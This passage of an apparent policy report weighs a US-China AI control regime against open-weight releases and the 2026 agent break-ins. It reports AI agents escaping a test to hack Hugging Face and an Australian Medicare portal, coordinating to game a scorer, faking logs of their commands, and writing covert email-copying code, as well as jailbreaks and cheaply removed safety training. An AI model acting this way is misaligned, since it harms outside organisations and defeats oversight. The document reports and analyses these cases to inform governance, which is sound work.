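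Gomes also points out that closed models are less secure than they look. In one experiment, researchers undid the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service, using ten examples and less than 20 cents. OpenAI could still close the account, improve its checks or withdraw the model. Developers permanently lose those options once they publish a model's weights, as AISI notes. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again.

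Supporters of restriction reply that even a few months are valuable. Defenders with the best closed model can find and fix flaws in widely used software before attackers have an open model that finds the same flaws. If, hypothetically, organisations fix half of the remaining vulnerable machines every month, about 6 percent are still vulnerable after four months and fewer than 1 percent after seven. If fixing each half takes three months, the figures are about 40 percent and 20 percent. The same delay therefore helps an organisation much more if it installs updates quickly.

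Publishing a software fix can help attackers. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on six Firefox releases for roughly $1,000 each, using security fixes that the developers had published but not yet sent to users. The model did not have to discover the flaws because the fixes revealed them. A lead in finding flaws is therefore less useful than it seems if the fix is public for weeks before it reaches users.

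Open models also help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 during the July break-in by OpenAI agents, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic of open release whom The Next Web also quotes, thinks that is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. He seems right about hospitals. A large technology company may gain more from an open model than its attackers do, but an agency meant to prevent catastrophes has to worry about the slowest important organisations, such as a regional power company.

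The case for delay is weaker in biology. A software company can often repair a flaw within days, but a vaccine takes months at best, and better building ventilation takes years. Four months of warning would do little against an engineered pathogen. AISI's results do not show how far open models lag in biology, and the institute warns against using them to estimate that lag.

### Release, theft, chips or use

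Publishing model weights is the fastest known way for advanced capability to reach everyone, so the sponsors would have to control that first. They could agree to test each model before its weights come out and hold back those that give serious help with attacks or weapons, without banning open models in general. But the rule would have to bind both countries' companies to prevent the safety arbitrage that Chan describes.

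Theft becomes the main worry once publication stops, because a thief gets the full capability immediately. Laboratories would also have to watch for distillation, because a customer with thousands of accounts can copy part of a model's ability without access to its weights. Under a pure exemption, no outside body would check how laboratories guard against either.

Chips matter more over years than over months. A rule that stopped training runs above 10²⁴ operations would have covered the leading open models of early 2026. Epoch AI estimates that training took 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations for DeepSeek V4-Pro and a little over half as many for Kimi K2.5. A rule at 10²⁶, the level at which Belfield would have companies notify their governments, would have covered neither. The stricter rule would have to apply in China and the United States, because the companies trained the models there.

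Controls on use are the easiest to introduce, but they fail first because they do not reach copies on private computers. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards matched frontier performance within a year. Controls built into data-centre chips, like those Gomes proposes, would not reach these cards unless manufacturers also added them to ordinary computers. Even then, millions of older cards would lack them.

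## The AI agent break-ins of 2026: harm from programmes that would be exempt

Keeping powerful AI from outsiders is enough only if the insiders can handle it safely. In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) escaped from a test at OpenAI and broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts models and data for other developers. No terrorist, criminal or foreign government was involved. AI companies then found that their agents had broken into other organisations, including an Australian government health portal. An agency that policed only third parties and non-state actors might have had no authority over the laboratories responsible.

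### How OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack. Each agent had to break into software inside a closed test environment and bring back a hidden string of data as proof. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran with fewer safeguards than the company's public products because the test was meant to show the models' full abilities. Most of the trouble came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

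Some of the tasks were impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. OpenAI had meant the agents to work alone, but some discovered that they could leave messages on a shared internal service, and some used that service to reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they ran their own commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

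Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from the safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents were on the message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. Some noted in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside their assignment, but took part anyway.

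The two investigations differ slightly on the purpose of the attack. OpenAI emphasises that the agents were looking for solutions to copy. METR thinks they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring software worked, so that they could trick it into passing them on impossible tasks. Most already had the hidden data they needed, but expected the scorer also to check how they had got it. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the attack did not improve their scores.

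Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, said the company did not know which model the attacker had used, but suggested it was either a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an unrestricted open-weight one. Hugging Face also reported the attack to law enforcement. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, six days after the attack ended. The next day, OpenAI's investigators linked the alarm to the intrusion and told Hugging Face. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

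OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. In its longer technical report, OpenAI says that in late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June an alert led staff to the hacking tests, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop the tests. On 5 July, investigators found that somebody had taken administrator-level control of the shared service. They took it offline and closed the routes they knew about, and the tests resumed on 7 July. The people leading the response did not yet understand how much the agents were communicating.

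A foreign inspector might also have failed, since OpenAI's engineers had more access to the system and knew more about it than any visitor would, and they still misjudged it. A simpler rule could have worked, requiring a company whose agents escape isolation to stop the tests until someone outside the company has reviewed the escape. The alert of 27 June would have triggered it two weeks before the attack. But no outside body had the authority to impose such a rule.

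METR's investigators came at OpenAI's invitation, rather like IAEA inspectors visiting a civilian plant in a nuclear-weapon state. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine and could remove any non-public information from their report. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where noted. It also admits that it made some drafting decisions so as not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators, a concern that inspectors with a legal right of entry would not have.

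The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has since called for deeper investigations after such incidents. Independent researchers would try to trace the misbehaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's remedy would work. METR thinks this could take weeks or months. A laboratory under a pure exemption could refuse to allow such an investigation.

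### The Medicare portal, and what other companies found

On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. It took some non-public data, though OpenAI found no sign that it had seen patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August but waited 29 days before emailing the agency that runs the portal, and it used an address meant for tips from the public. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days later.

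OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney in October. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he agreed Australia might never have discovered the breach if the company had not sent the email. By then, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* adds that the company had begun monitoring models in real time during training, and had told the state of New South Wales about a more recent hack within 48 hours.

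OpenAI's disclosure in July led Anthropic to check its own records, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic discloses that Claude hacked three organizations during internal tests* (2026). Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. Meta has also said its AI systems hacked into places they should not have, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

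Another case may have involved Google's technology. In October a private research company, Trajectory Labs, told agents to find the official answers to mathematics problems that did not exist, and repeatedly ordered them never to give up. About 40 agents then searched the live website of Epoch AI, which runs the mathematics test, for administrators' credentials and confidential records. Trajectory Labs said the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI could not confirm this, according to AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, a Russian account of the experiment.

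### Attacks in which people misused AI

Outsiders have also used AI to attack. In May 2026, Google announced that criminals had used AI to find and weaponise a software flaw, according to California Insider's *Criminal Hackers Used AI to Find, Weaponize Software Flaw, Google Says*. The agency would have been designed for cases like this, but a rule against criminals is useful only if somebody can find them or cut off their access to models.

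Six months earlier, in November 2025, Anthropic had described a more ambitious campaign. Hackers got Claude to attack about thirty organisations around the world by telling it that it was doing defensive work for a security company. They broke into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people stepping in only for a few important decisions. Anthropic was highly confident that the Chinese state had sponsored the group.

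A ban on non-state actors would have covered the attackers if they were freelancers who planned to sell what they stole, but not if Anthropic is right that they worked for one of the two likely sponsors. Outsiders often cannot tell which is true, and the government that knows has the strongest reason to deny involvement. Anthropic closed the attackers' accounts without needing to settle the question. A safeguard built into a model works the same way whoever is using it, whereas nobody can enforce a rule about non-state actors until someone establishes who the user works for.

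### Which cases the rule would have covered

The table applies the rule of a regime that restrains only third parties and non-state actors. It assumes that the United States and China sponsor the regime and that each vouches for its leading companies.

| Incident | Who ran the AI | Under the rule | Would the US–China incident channel have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | OpenAI | Exempt | No, the victim was American |
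| Medicare portal | OpenAI | Exempt | No, Australia is not part of it |
| Break-ins reported by Anthropic and Meta | The companies themselves | Exempt | Only if a victim was Chinese |
| Search of Epoch AI's website | Trajectory Labs | Restrained, unless a sponsor vouched for it | No, the target was American |
| Software flaw, May 2026 | Criminals | Restrained | Perhaps, to share information about them |
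| Espionage campaign, 2025 | Reportedly a Chinese state group | Exempt if it worked for Beijing | Possibly, but Beijing would be the accused |

The first three rows would change completely without the assumption about vouching. Resolution 1540's definition of a non-state actor, read literally, covers private companies acting on their own authority, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, as well as criminal gangs. The agency could then inspect nearly all the most advanced AI in the United States, and only government laboratories would be exempt.

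The US government would be unlikely to accept that reading, and the sponsors would probably write a definition that exempted any company they had licensed or approved. The US government would then be accountable to other countries for OpenAI's conduct, even though no federal regulator had the power to stop the tests of June and July.

A compromise would exempt the programmes a company trains but not the harm they do abroad. The sponsor would not have to admit inspectors, but its companies would have to report any break-in promptly, preserve the records and pay for the damage. Such a rule would have helped Australia a good deal in August. Kwon told the Sydney inquiry that OpenAI would support mandatory reporting (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026). But a reporting duty applies only after an escape, and a company cannot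 report an escape it has not noticed.

American law already reaches these programmes to some extent. Fifteen states have demanded explanations from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California sued the company on 16 November for unfair competition and creating a public nuisance. The state alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. KPBS reports that this is more than the company had disclosed publicly. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. A court could impose safeguards that no foreign inspector would be allowed to demand. But California sued four months after the attack, and other countries cannot count on an American state to sue on their behalf.

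The incident channel would have done little in these cases because it connects only two governments. It could stop a Chinese victim from blaming the American government for an accident, which is a real danger, since Hugging Face did not know for days who had attacked it. Officials would also have to avoid false alarms. After a series of computer failures in November, the American homeland security secretary repeated a contact's theory that superintelligence might be responsible, while saying he was 98 percent certain that the failures were not cyberattacks. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that investigators found ordinary faults, such as a software bug and a router installation.

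### How much risk the agency could remove

None of these incidents was a catastrophe, so we cannot use them to estimate how likely one is, but they show that dangerous behaviour can start in a sponsor's laboratory as well as outside it. How much this limits the agency depends on how large the risk from sponsors' laboratories is compared with the risk from elsewhere.

Let *s* be the chance in any year of a catastrophe that starts with the sponsors, whether through loss of control, war between them or abuse of power. Let *t* be the chance of one from third parties and *n* the chance of one from non-state actors. If the three are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is

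*p* = 1 − (1 − *s*)(1 − *t*)(1 − *n*),

and the chance of at least one in ten years is 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰. Now suppose that the agency is very effective and cuts both *t* and *n* by 80 percent, while *s* stays the same. All the inputs below are invented.

| Yearly chances | Ten-year chance without the agency | With *t* and *n* cut by 80% | With *t* and *n* at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| *s* = 2%, *t* = 0.5%, *n* = 1% | 30% | 21% | 18% |
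| *s* = 0.2%, *t* = 0.5%, *n* = 3% | 31% | 9% | 2% |

The two worlds start out about equally dangerous. The agency removes more than two thirds of the ten-year risk in the world where most of the danger comes from outsiders, but less than a third where most of it comes from the sponsors. In that second world, even a perfect agency would leave an 18 percent chance of catastrophe, while halving *s* with no agency would bring the ten-year chance down to about 22 percent. A modest improvement in the sponsors' own laboratories would therefore reduce the risk nearly as much as an extremely successful effort against everyone else.

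The formula leaves out links between the sources, such as theft. In April 2026 Anthropic investigated a report that an unauthorised group had used its restricted Mythos model through an outside supplier's systems (Jungco, 2026, *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI*). If, in the second world, a dangerous model's weights are stolen or deliberately released from a sponsor's laboratory after five years and *n* returns to 3 percent, the ten-year chance is about 19 percent instead of 9.

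In the first world, the agency's gains disappear if faster racing between the sponsors raises *s* from 2 percent to about 3.2 percent. If the sponsors slow down and *s* falls to 1 percent, the ten-year chance drops to about 12 percent. An agency could therefore do more good or harm by changing how the sponsors behave than by inspecting other countries.

The sources of danger also shift over time. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to match the abilities of its July agents soon. Open-weight models have recently trailed the best closed ones by only a few months, so a kind of accident that can now happen only at a leading laboratory may soon be possible at a university or a small company. Part of *s* would then reappear in *t* and *n*. This is the best argument the July attack provides for the agency, because its inspectors could at least make third-country laboratories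 isolate their agents properly, even though OpenAI itself had failed to meet that standard.

### Misuse or loss of control: which danger is larger?

Nobody has measured *s*, *t* and *n*, and experts who have thought about the dangers for years disagree about their order. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said in November that "significant loss of control events" were already happening. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports his warning that similar events could easily occur in financial markets. It also cites the UN's scientific panel on AI, which defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system.

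The July attack meets the first two parts of that definition better than the third. OpenAI could not direct or contain the agents, but it began shutting down the tests once it understood what was happening. Someone who doubts that AI will permanently escape human control can reasonably call the episode a failure of monitoring. Russell would answer that the next agents will be better at hiding. METR found that some agents had already learned to make their records show a different command from the one they had run, though only on a small scale.

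In an essay in September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar behaviour might be able to take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Amodei heads a competing laboratory, and his essay argued for slowing the industry down. Such damage would far exceed anything reported so far, but would still be well short of human extinction.

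Others worry more about what people will do with AI. Eric Schmidt, one of the three people behind "Superintelligence Strategy", told the BBC in February 2025 that his real fear was an attack by terrorists or states such as North Korea and Iran. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, in which 73 percent expressed substantial or extreme concern that AI would help dangerous groups make tools such as engineered viruses. A smaller share were as concerned about a powerful system with badly chosen goals. But the researchers were rating how much each scenario worried them, and a person can worry more about a likely attack than about a less likely but permanent disaster. They also answered in 2023, long before the first break-ins by AI agents.

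The case for putting misuse first is that terrorists and criminals want to do harm, whereas a laboratory wants to prevent it and will usually correct a mistake that embarrasses it. There are also many more potential attackers than leading laboratories, and only one attacker has to succeed. The agents of July were trying to pass a test, not to destroy anything, but an attacker could tell the same agents to shut down a hospital. Kwon said in Sydney that others might do on purpose what OpenAI's agents had done by accident.

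But laboratories have the most capable systems first and run them with safeguards switched off, as OpenAI did in July. They can also start tens of thousands of agents at once, which few criminals could afford. Good intentions help only if developers understand what they have built. In November OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written programs to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but had never run them. The company said it suspected, but was not certain, that training meant to make its models resist manipulation had caused the behaviour.

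Counting the incidents of 2026 does not settle the dispute. AI companies were searching their own records for break-ins, and OpenAI alone was spending more than $500,000 a day on this. Criminals and spies publish no such reviews, so their attacks are probably undercounted. But the companies decide what to disclose, and California alleges that OpenAI has held information back. More importantly, a list of computer break-ins provides almost no evidence about biological attacks, the misuse that many experts fear most.

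Some people who doubt that AI will escape human control also doubt that this kind of agency is the answer. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which a system pursues the wrong goals with disastrous results, a speculative risk. They would defend against misuse mainly by strengthening the targets, for instance with better software security and closer screening of biological materials. They oppose nonproliferation because they think it would be hard to enforce and would concentrate AI in a few places where one failure could affect everyone.

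## How the excluded states have answered

Governments outside the United States and China have reasons to dislike a plan that keeps advanced AI in a few places. They would have to police their companies and citizens under rules that two other countries wrote, and an accident in either country's laboratories could still affect them. In 2026 these governments took up two alternatives. In July, 29 countries, including China, agreed to found an organisation in Shanghai for cooperation on AI. In September, a largely different group, led by Finland and Norway, asked for international oversight of the most advanced models, whoever builds them.

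### The September call

The Finnish and Norwegian leaders launched their statement in New York on 21 September, during the UN General Assembly and three days before Trump received Xi in Washington. The Finnish president's office published it as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Its 22 signatories came from 20 countries and the European Commission, and included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, South Africa and Kenya. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* notes that the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign. India, Japan and South Korea did not sign either.

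The signatories want companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing", and to give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure every region has access to expertise and trusted testing. They also ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

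Such a body would respond to what a model can do, regardless of who owns it. If an Indian laboratory and an American one each trained a model that could design a pathogen, a condominium would inspect only the Indian one. Under the September proposal, governments would meet over either model, including governments with no advanced AI of their own. The text exempts no country, but it does not mention military programmes, so a government could still claim an exemption for them when states negotiated the details.

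The call is not binding, and Hindustan Times points out that it specifies no thresholds and creates no agency. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* adds that it does not openly suggest slowing AI down. Testing before deployment would not have prevented the July attack on Hugging Face, because the attack began during a test. A body that convenes states after a model has crossed a threshold might also act too late, and it could not order a laboratory to stop.

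Seven weeks later, President Macron of France held a meeting on AI safety in Paris and by video. Six governments and ten companies signed the resulting declaration, which cites the September call. The governments were France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain, and the companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. According to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), they will follow safety standards "across the model lifecycle", which should cover training and internal tests as well as release.

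However, "competent national authorities" set or recognise these standards. For OpenAI and Anthropic, the competent authority is presumably American, and no federal regulator can yet stop a release. The companies could therefore keep their Paris promise and still face no more limits than their own government wanted.

Bessent took part in the meeting, but the United States did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta, as Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports. A French safety group, CeSIA, said the declaration lacked teeth. Britain and Japan attended without signing. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* reports that the Japanese prime minister stressed afterwards that countries could supervise models in different ways. Even the signatories' published texts differ on how much checking they want. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026)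 lists verification among the matters that need immediate results, while the Canadian version omits the word. (This may be only an editing slip.)

### China's organisation in Shanghai

The founders of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) signed their agreement on 16 July. They included China, Russia, Brazil, Cuba, Serbia and many African and Asian countries, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* reports that eight more countries joined soon afterwards.

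WAICO offers its members a seat in an organisation that promises to spread the benefits of AI. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) gives its aims as promoting cooperation and ensuring that AI is "beneficial, safe and fair". It mentions no inspections, limits on models or penalties, and SESEC says the organisation was still settling its leadership and governance. Binding rules may follow, but for now neither China nor the countries that join seem to take on any duty to stop a dangerous project.

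UN Secretary-General Guterres attended the signing. Caixin's *世界人工智能合作组织在上海成立 29个创始成员国签署协定* (2026) reports that he called open source an important way to make AI widely available and praised China's experience with it. In September he welcomed the Finnish and Norwegian call, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland*. It is hard to see how both policies could apply to the most dangerous models, because no institution can recall a model once its developer has published the weights.

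China gains a good deal by courting countries that a condominium would restrain. They are customers for its models and have votes at the UN. Their membership also supports China's claim to be sharing AI while the United States withholds it. PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* draws a similar contrast. If the talks with Washington fail, China will already have a coalition. In the 1950s the nuclear superpowers similarly shared civilian technology to win clients, and only later agreed to restrain them.

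The United States also recruits partners, through Pax Silica, an initiative begun in 2025 and meant to build secure supply chains for AI, chips and critical raw materials. India is a member, and so is Norway, one of the two countries behind the September call. The Norwegian government announced its membership in *Norway Joins the Pax Silica Initiative*. Kazakhstan signed the September call and is also a founding member of WAICO. The excluded states are therefore not a single bloc, and many are trying to stay on good terms with at least one of the leaders.

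To form a condominium, each sponsor would have to restrain some of the partners it has been recruiting. Iran signed the WAICO agreement on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). Washington would probably make Iran one of its top priorities for denial of advanced AI, and Beijing would then have to help police a state it had just welcomed. Iran's membership might make that easier, since China could threaten to withdraw its help, but other members would then have less trust in China's promise to share.

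### The case against a duopoly

*AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly*, an opinion article in India's *The Tribune*, warns that Washington and Beijing may end up setting rules for everyone. They have agreed to create a channel for AI incidents without publicly defining an incident, which the article compares to a hotline that nobody knows when to pick up. It argues that India should influence the definitions of "incident" and "capability threshold" now, before the two governments present them to the world as settled.

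The definitions could matter to other countries. Australia would surely count the break-in at its Medicare portal as an incident, whereas two governments trying to avoid a war with each other might count only attacks on themselves. Thresholds could also affect economic growth. If the sponsors forbade everyone else to train models more capable than those of 2026 while they kept improving their own, India would fall further behind every year. According to The Tribune, India has consistently argued that governance must not freeze the gap in capability.

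The excluded states also object that they cannot check the systems that might harm them. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, signed the September call days after his office heard about the Medicare break-in, which had happened three months earlier.

Even a government willing to accept the rules might fear dependence. In *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, Winter-Levy (2026) points out that the American order cutting off foreign users in June came less than two weeks after Anthropic had extended Mythos access to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. Winter-Levy calls the gap between the best systems and open or cheap alternatives the "frontier premium," and the larger it is, the more a country loses when Washington cuts it off.

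Open models trail the best models by only a few months, so a country that loses access to the best American model can turn to a Chinese one. If joint American-Chinese oversight succeeded, it would remove that fallback by stopping companies in both countries from publishing their most dangerous models. The gap between open models and the best ones would widen, leaving the excluded states more dependent on the sponsors and making every later threat to withdraw access more serious.

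Defenders of a two-power arrangement reply that two governments can agree faster than 193, and that the United States and China hold most of the AI capability. This is a good argument against the middle powers going ahead alone. But it is also a reason to apply the rules to the United States and China first, and the arrangement would exempt them.

The two governments have not been especially fast either, since they had published no protocol by early December. The September signatories did produce a text, but agreeing to explore an institution is much easier than deciding which models to withhold.

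### What the excluded states can withhold

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Japan, Germany, Taiwan and South Korea also have companies that the industry would struggle to replace. Winter-Levy thinks such leverage is valuable in almost every scenario for AI. But an embargo would work slowly, because chips already in data centres would keep running and existing factories could operate until they needed parts or repairs. It might cripple a programme over five years but hardly affect it over six months. The Netherlands also has less to withhold from China, because it already blocks sales of ASML's best machines there.

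Forethought, a research organisation, suggests in an essay that middle powers host data centres in return for guaranteed access to the best models. It thinks AI companies would also benefit, because foreign sites would strengthen their position in disputes with the American government. A host could later refuse permits or cut off the electricity, though it would lose its access to the models if the company retaliated.

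A regime against non-state actors depends on the police, courts and customs officers of other countries, including those with no chip industry. Neither sponsor can arrest a hacker, check who is renting servers or intercept smuggled chips on another country's territory without that country's help.

Excluded states on the Security Council can also use their votes. If the sponsors asked the Council to legislate, as it did against private weapons programmes, they would need nine of its fifteen votes and no veto. Russia, Britain or France could each veto the resolution. Even if all five permanent members voted in favour, the resolution would need votes from four of the ten elected members, so any seven of them could defeat it by abstaining.

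In its essay, Forethought says allies such as Britain, Japan and South Korea should use their leverage more boldly. It thinks American companies will probably build superintelligence first, and advises the allies to help the United States in return for continued access to frontier AI. If Washington refused, they would have to be willing to sell their chips and equipment to China instead. Later they might demand "kill switches" that would let them destroy American data centres if Washington broke the bargain. This resembles MAIM, except that the threat would come from allies.

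The essay's fallback is to demand a superintelligence that would refuse to help the United States or China crush other countries. Forethought concedes that this could require the United States to hand over power to AI permanently, and that it would be very hard to verify. Inspectors would have to check how the developers had trained the system and also establish that nobody could later retrain, replace or destroy it.

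The threat to turn to China works only if China will compete with the United States for partners. The Tribune also relies on that rivalry when it predicts that competition for markets will limit collusion and give India some leverage. But in a condominium, the two powers agree to stop competing for partners. The nuclear superpowers similarly made it harder for buyers to play suppliers off against each other. Middle powers therefore have the most leverage before the sponsors reach an agreement, and could lose much of it afterwards.

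Carrying out the threat would be risky for everyone. If the allies supplied China with their best equipment, China could catch up faster, and both leaders might respond by cutting safety work. Forethought itself lists a greater chance of war and extreme competition among the disadvantages of stronger middle powers. It also lists as an advantage that they might press both leaders to slow down.

### Rachman's doubts

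In a column published in Spanish by Búsqueda as *Las limitaciones del plan de las potencias medias*, Gideon Rachman of the Financial Times accepts that the middle powers should cooperate but doubts that cooperation can free them from the two leaders. He notes that investors recently valued Mistral, often called Europe's leading AI company, at about $24 billion. When Anthropic's shares began trading in November, investors valued it at $1.5 trillion, more than sixty times as much. Europe could reduce its dependence on American fuel by switching to renewable energy, but China is the main producer of solar panels and batteries.

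Rachman also sees no one who could speak for the middle powers. Japan and South Korea have long had tense relations, and he thinks India would reject being called a middle power. For talks on Ukraine, the Europeans have proposed a negotiating team of five governments and two EU institutions.

The valuations show that Europe is unlikely to match the American laboratories, but a country can withhold equipment from them without having a comparable laboratory of its own. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) similarly argues that countries unable to match the leaders individually can still preserve some choice by acting together. Rachman's point about unity is harder to answer, because the Dutch government could stop ASML's exports without other countries' help but would then face American retaliation alone, and it relies on the United States for its defence. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan,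 which could make an embargo much more effective, also depend on American protection.

### What would buy consent, and what refusal would do

Non-nuclear states accepted inspection partly in return for help with civilian nuclear power. An AI regime would probably have to offer access to the sponsors' models, and the excluded states would have to believe the access would last. Suppose, with invented numbers, that such access is worth 10 a year to a country and that the open models and domestic projects it would have to give up are worth 6 a year, so that refusing is worth 30 over five years.

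If access has a 90 percent chance of surviving each year, and any cut-off is permanent, complying is worth

10 × (0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + 0.9⁴ + 0.9⁵) ≈ 37.

At 80 percent a year it is worth only about 27, and the country is better off refusing. After the order of June 2026, a cautious government might well choose the lower figure.

The sponsors could make access harder to withdraw by placing copies of their models in data centres abroad, under local control. But each new site would be another place from which someone could steal the weights, so an arrangement meant to secure help against proliferation would also make proliferation more likely.

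The sponsors could instead offer excluded states a say in decisions and a limited right of inspection. Australia, for example, might accept restrictions on its own laboratories if it could send investigators to OpenAI after a break-in. This would cost the sponsors little money and would not spread model weights, but it would end part of their exemption.

Even one small country's refusal could matter, because a country with too few chips to train an advanced model could still host open models without vetting users. Criminals could then rent servers there, much as Khan's network sought out countries with weak export laws. The sponsors could stop selling the country chips, impose sanctions or threaten force, but its existing chips would keep working, and sanctions would need the help of neighbours who might share its complaints. If the country belonged to WAICO or Pax Silica, one sponsor would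 also have a reason to protect it.

Most reluctant governments would probably comply badly instead of refusing. They could pass the required laws and send reports to a committee, but not enforce the laws on their cloud companies. Without inspectors in those countries, the sponsors might not find this out until after an attack.

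## Agreements that also bind their sponsors: chemical weapons and a draft AI halt

Excluded states would have less reason to resist an AI agency if its sponsors followed the same rules. Great powers rarely agree to that, but the United States and the Soviet Union eventually accepted it for chemical weapons. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China do the same for AI.

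### How the superpowers gave up a chemical exemption

On 1 June 1990, Presidents Bush and Gorbachev agreed to stop making chemical weapons and to destroy most of those they had. According to a White House fact sheet (1990), each country would begin destroying its declared stocks by the end of 1992, destroy half by the end of 1999, and have no more than 5,000 tons left by 2002. For the United States, this meant a cut of at least 80 percent. HISTORY.com's *George H.W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev agree to end production* (2010) describes the deal as partly an attempt to discourage smaller states from stockpiling the weapons.

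Each side's inspectors could not find chemical weapons that the other had never declared, though they could confirm what it destroyed. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that Soviet officials had told the Americans that the Soviet stockpile was about 40,000 tons, while the Pentagon estimated 75,000. If the Pentagon was right, Moscow could have declared 40,000 tons, passed every inspection and secretly kept 35,000 tons, seven times the agreed ceiling.

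The sponsors also planned a temporary exemption for themselves, under which each could still hold up to 500 tons eight years after a worldwide ban came into force. A conference would then decide whether enough states had joined for the two to destroy the rest. Other governments disliked this, and in May 1991 Bush dropped the demand. He also promised that the United States would not use chemical weapons, even in retaliation, once the ban was in force. The 1990 agreement never came into force, but the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since April 1997, went further than the sponsors had originally wanted.

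The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) forbids every party to develop, make, keep, transfer or use chemical weapons, and it has no privileged class of members. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague monitored the destruction of the stockpiles and still routinely visit ordinary factories that handle chemicals useful for weapons. Scher and colleagues note that members declared 97 production facilities.

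Any member can also demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory at short notice. The inspected state may cover sensitive equipment but may not refuse the inspection. The OPCW's council of 41 states can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours, so no state has a veto. But no member has ever asked for one, probably because an accuser who found nothing would be embarrassed and might face a demand in return.

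Eight countries declared a total of about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, and Russia and the United States held more than nine-tenths of it. Both missed the original deadline but destroyed everything they had declared. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in July 2023, 16 years late. By contrast, the nuclear superpowers added warheads for almost two decades after opening the NPT for signature.

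### American exceptions, and poison gas after the ban

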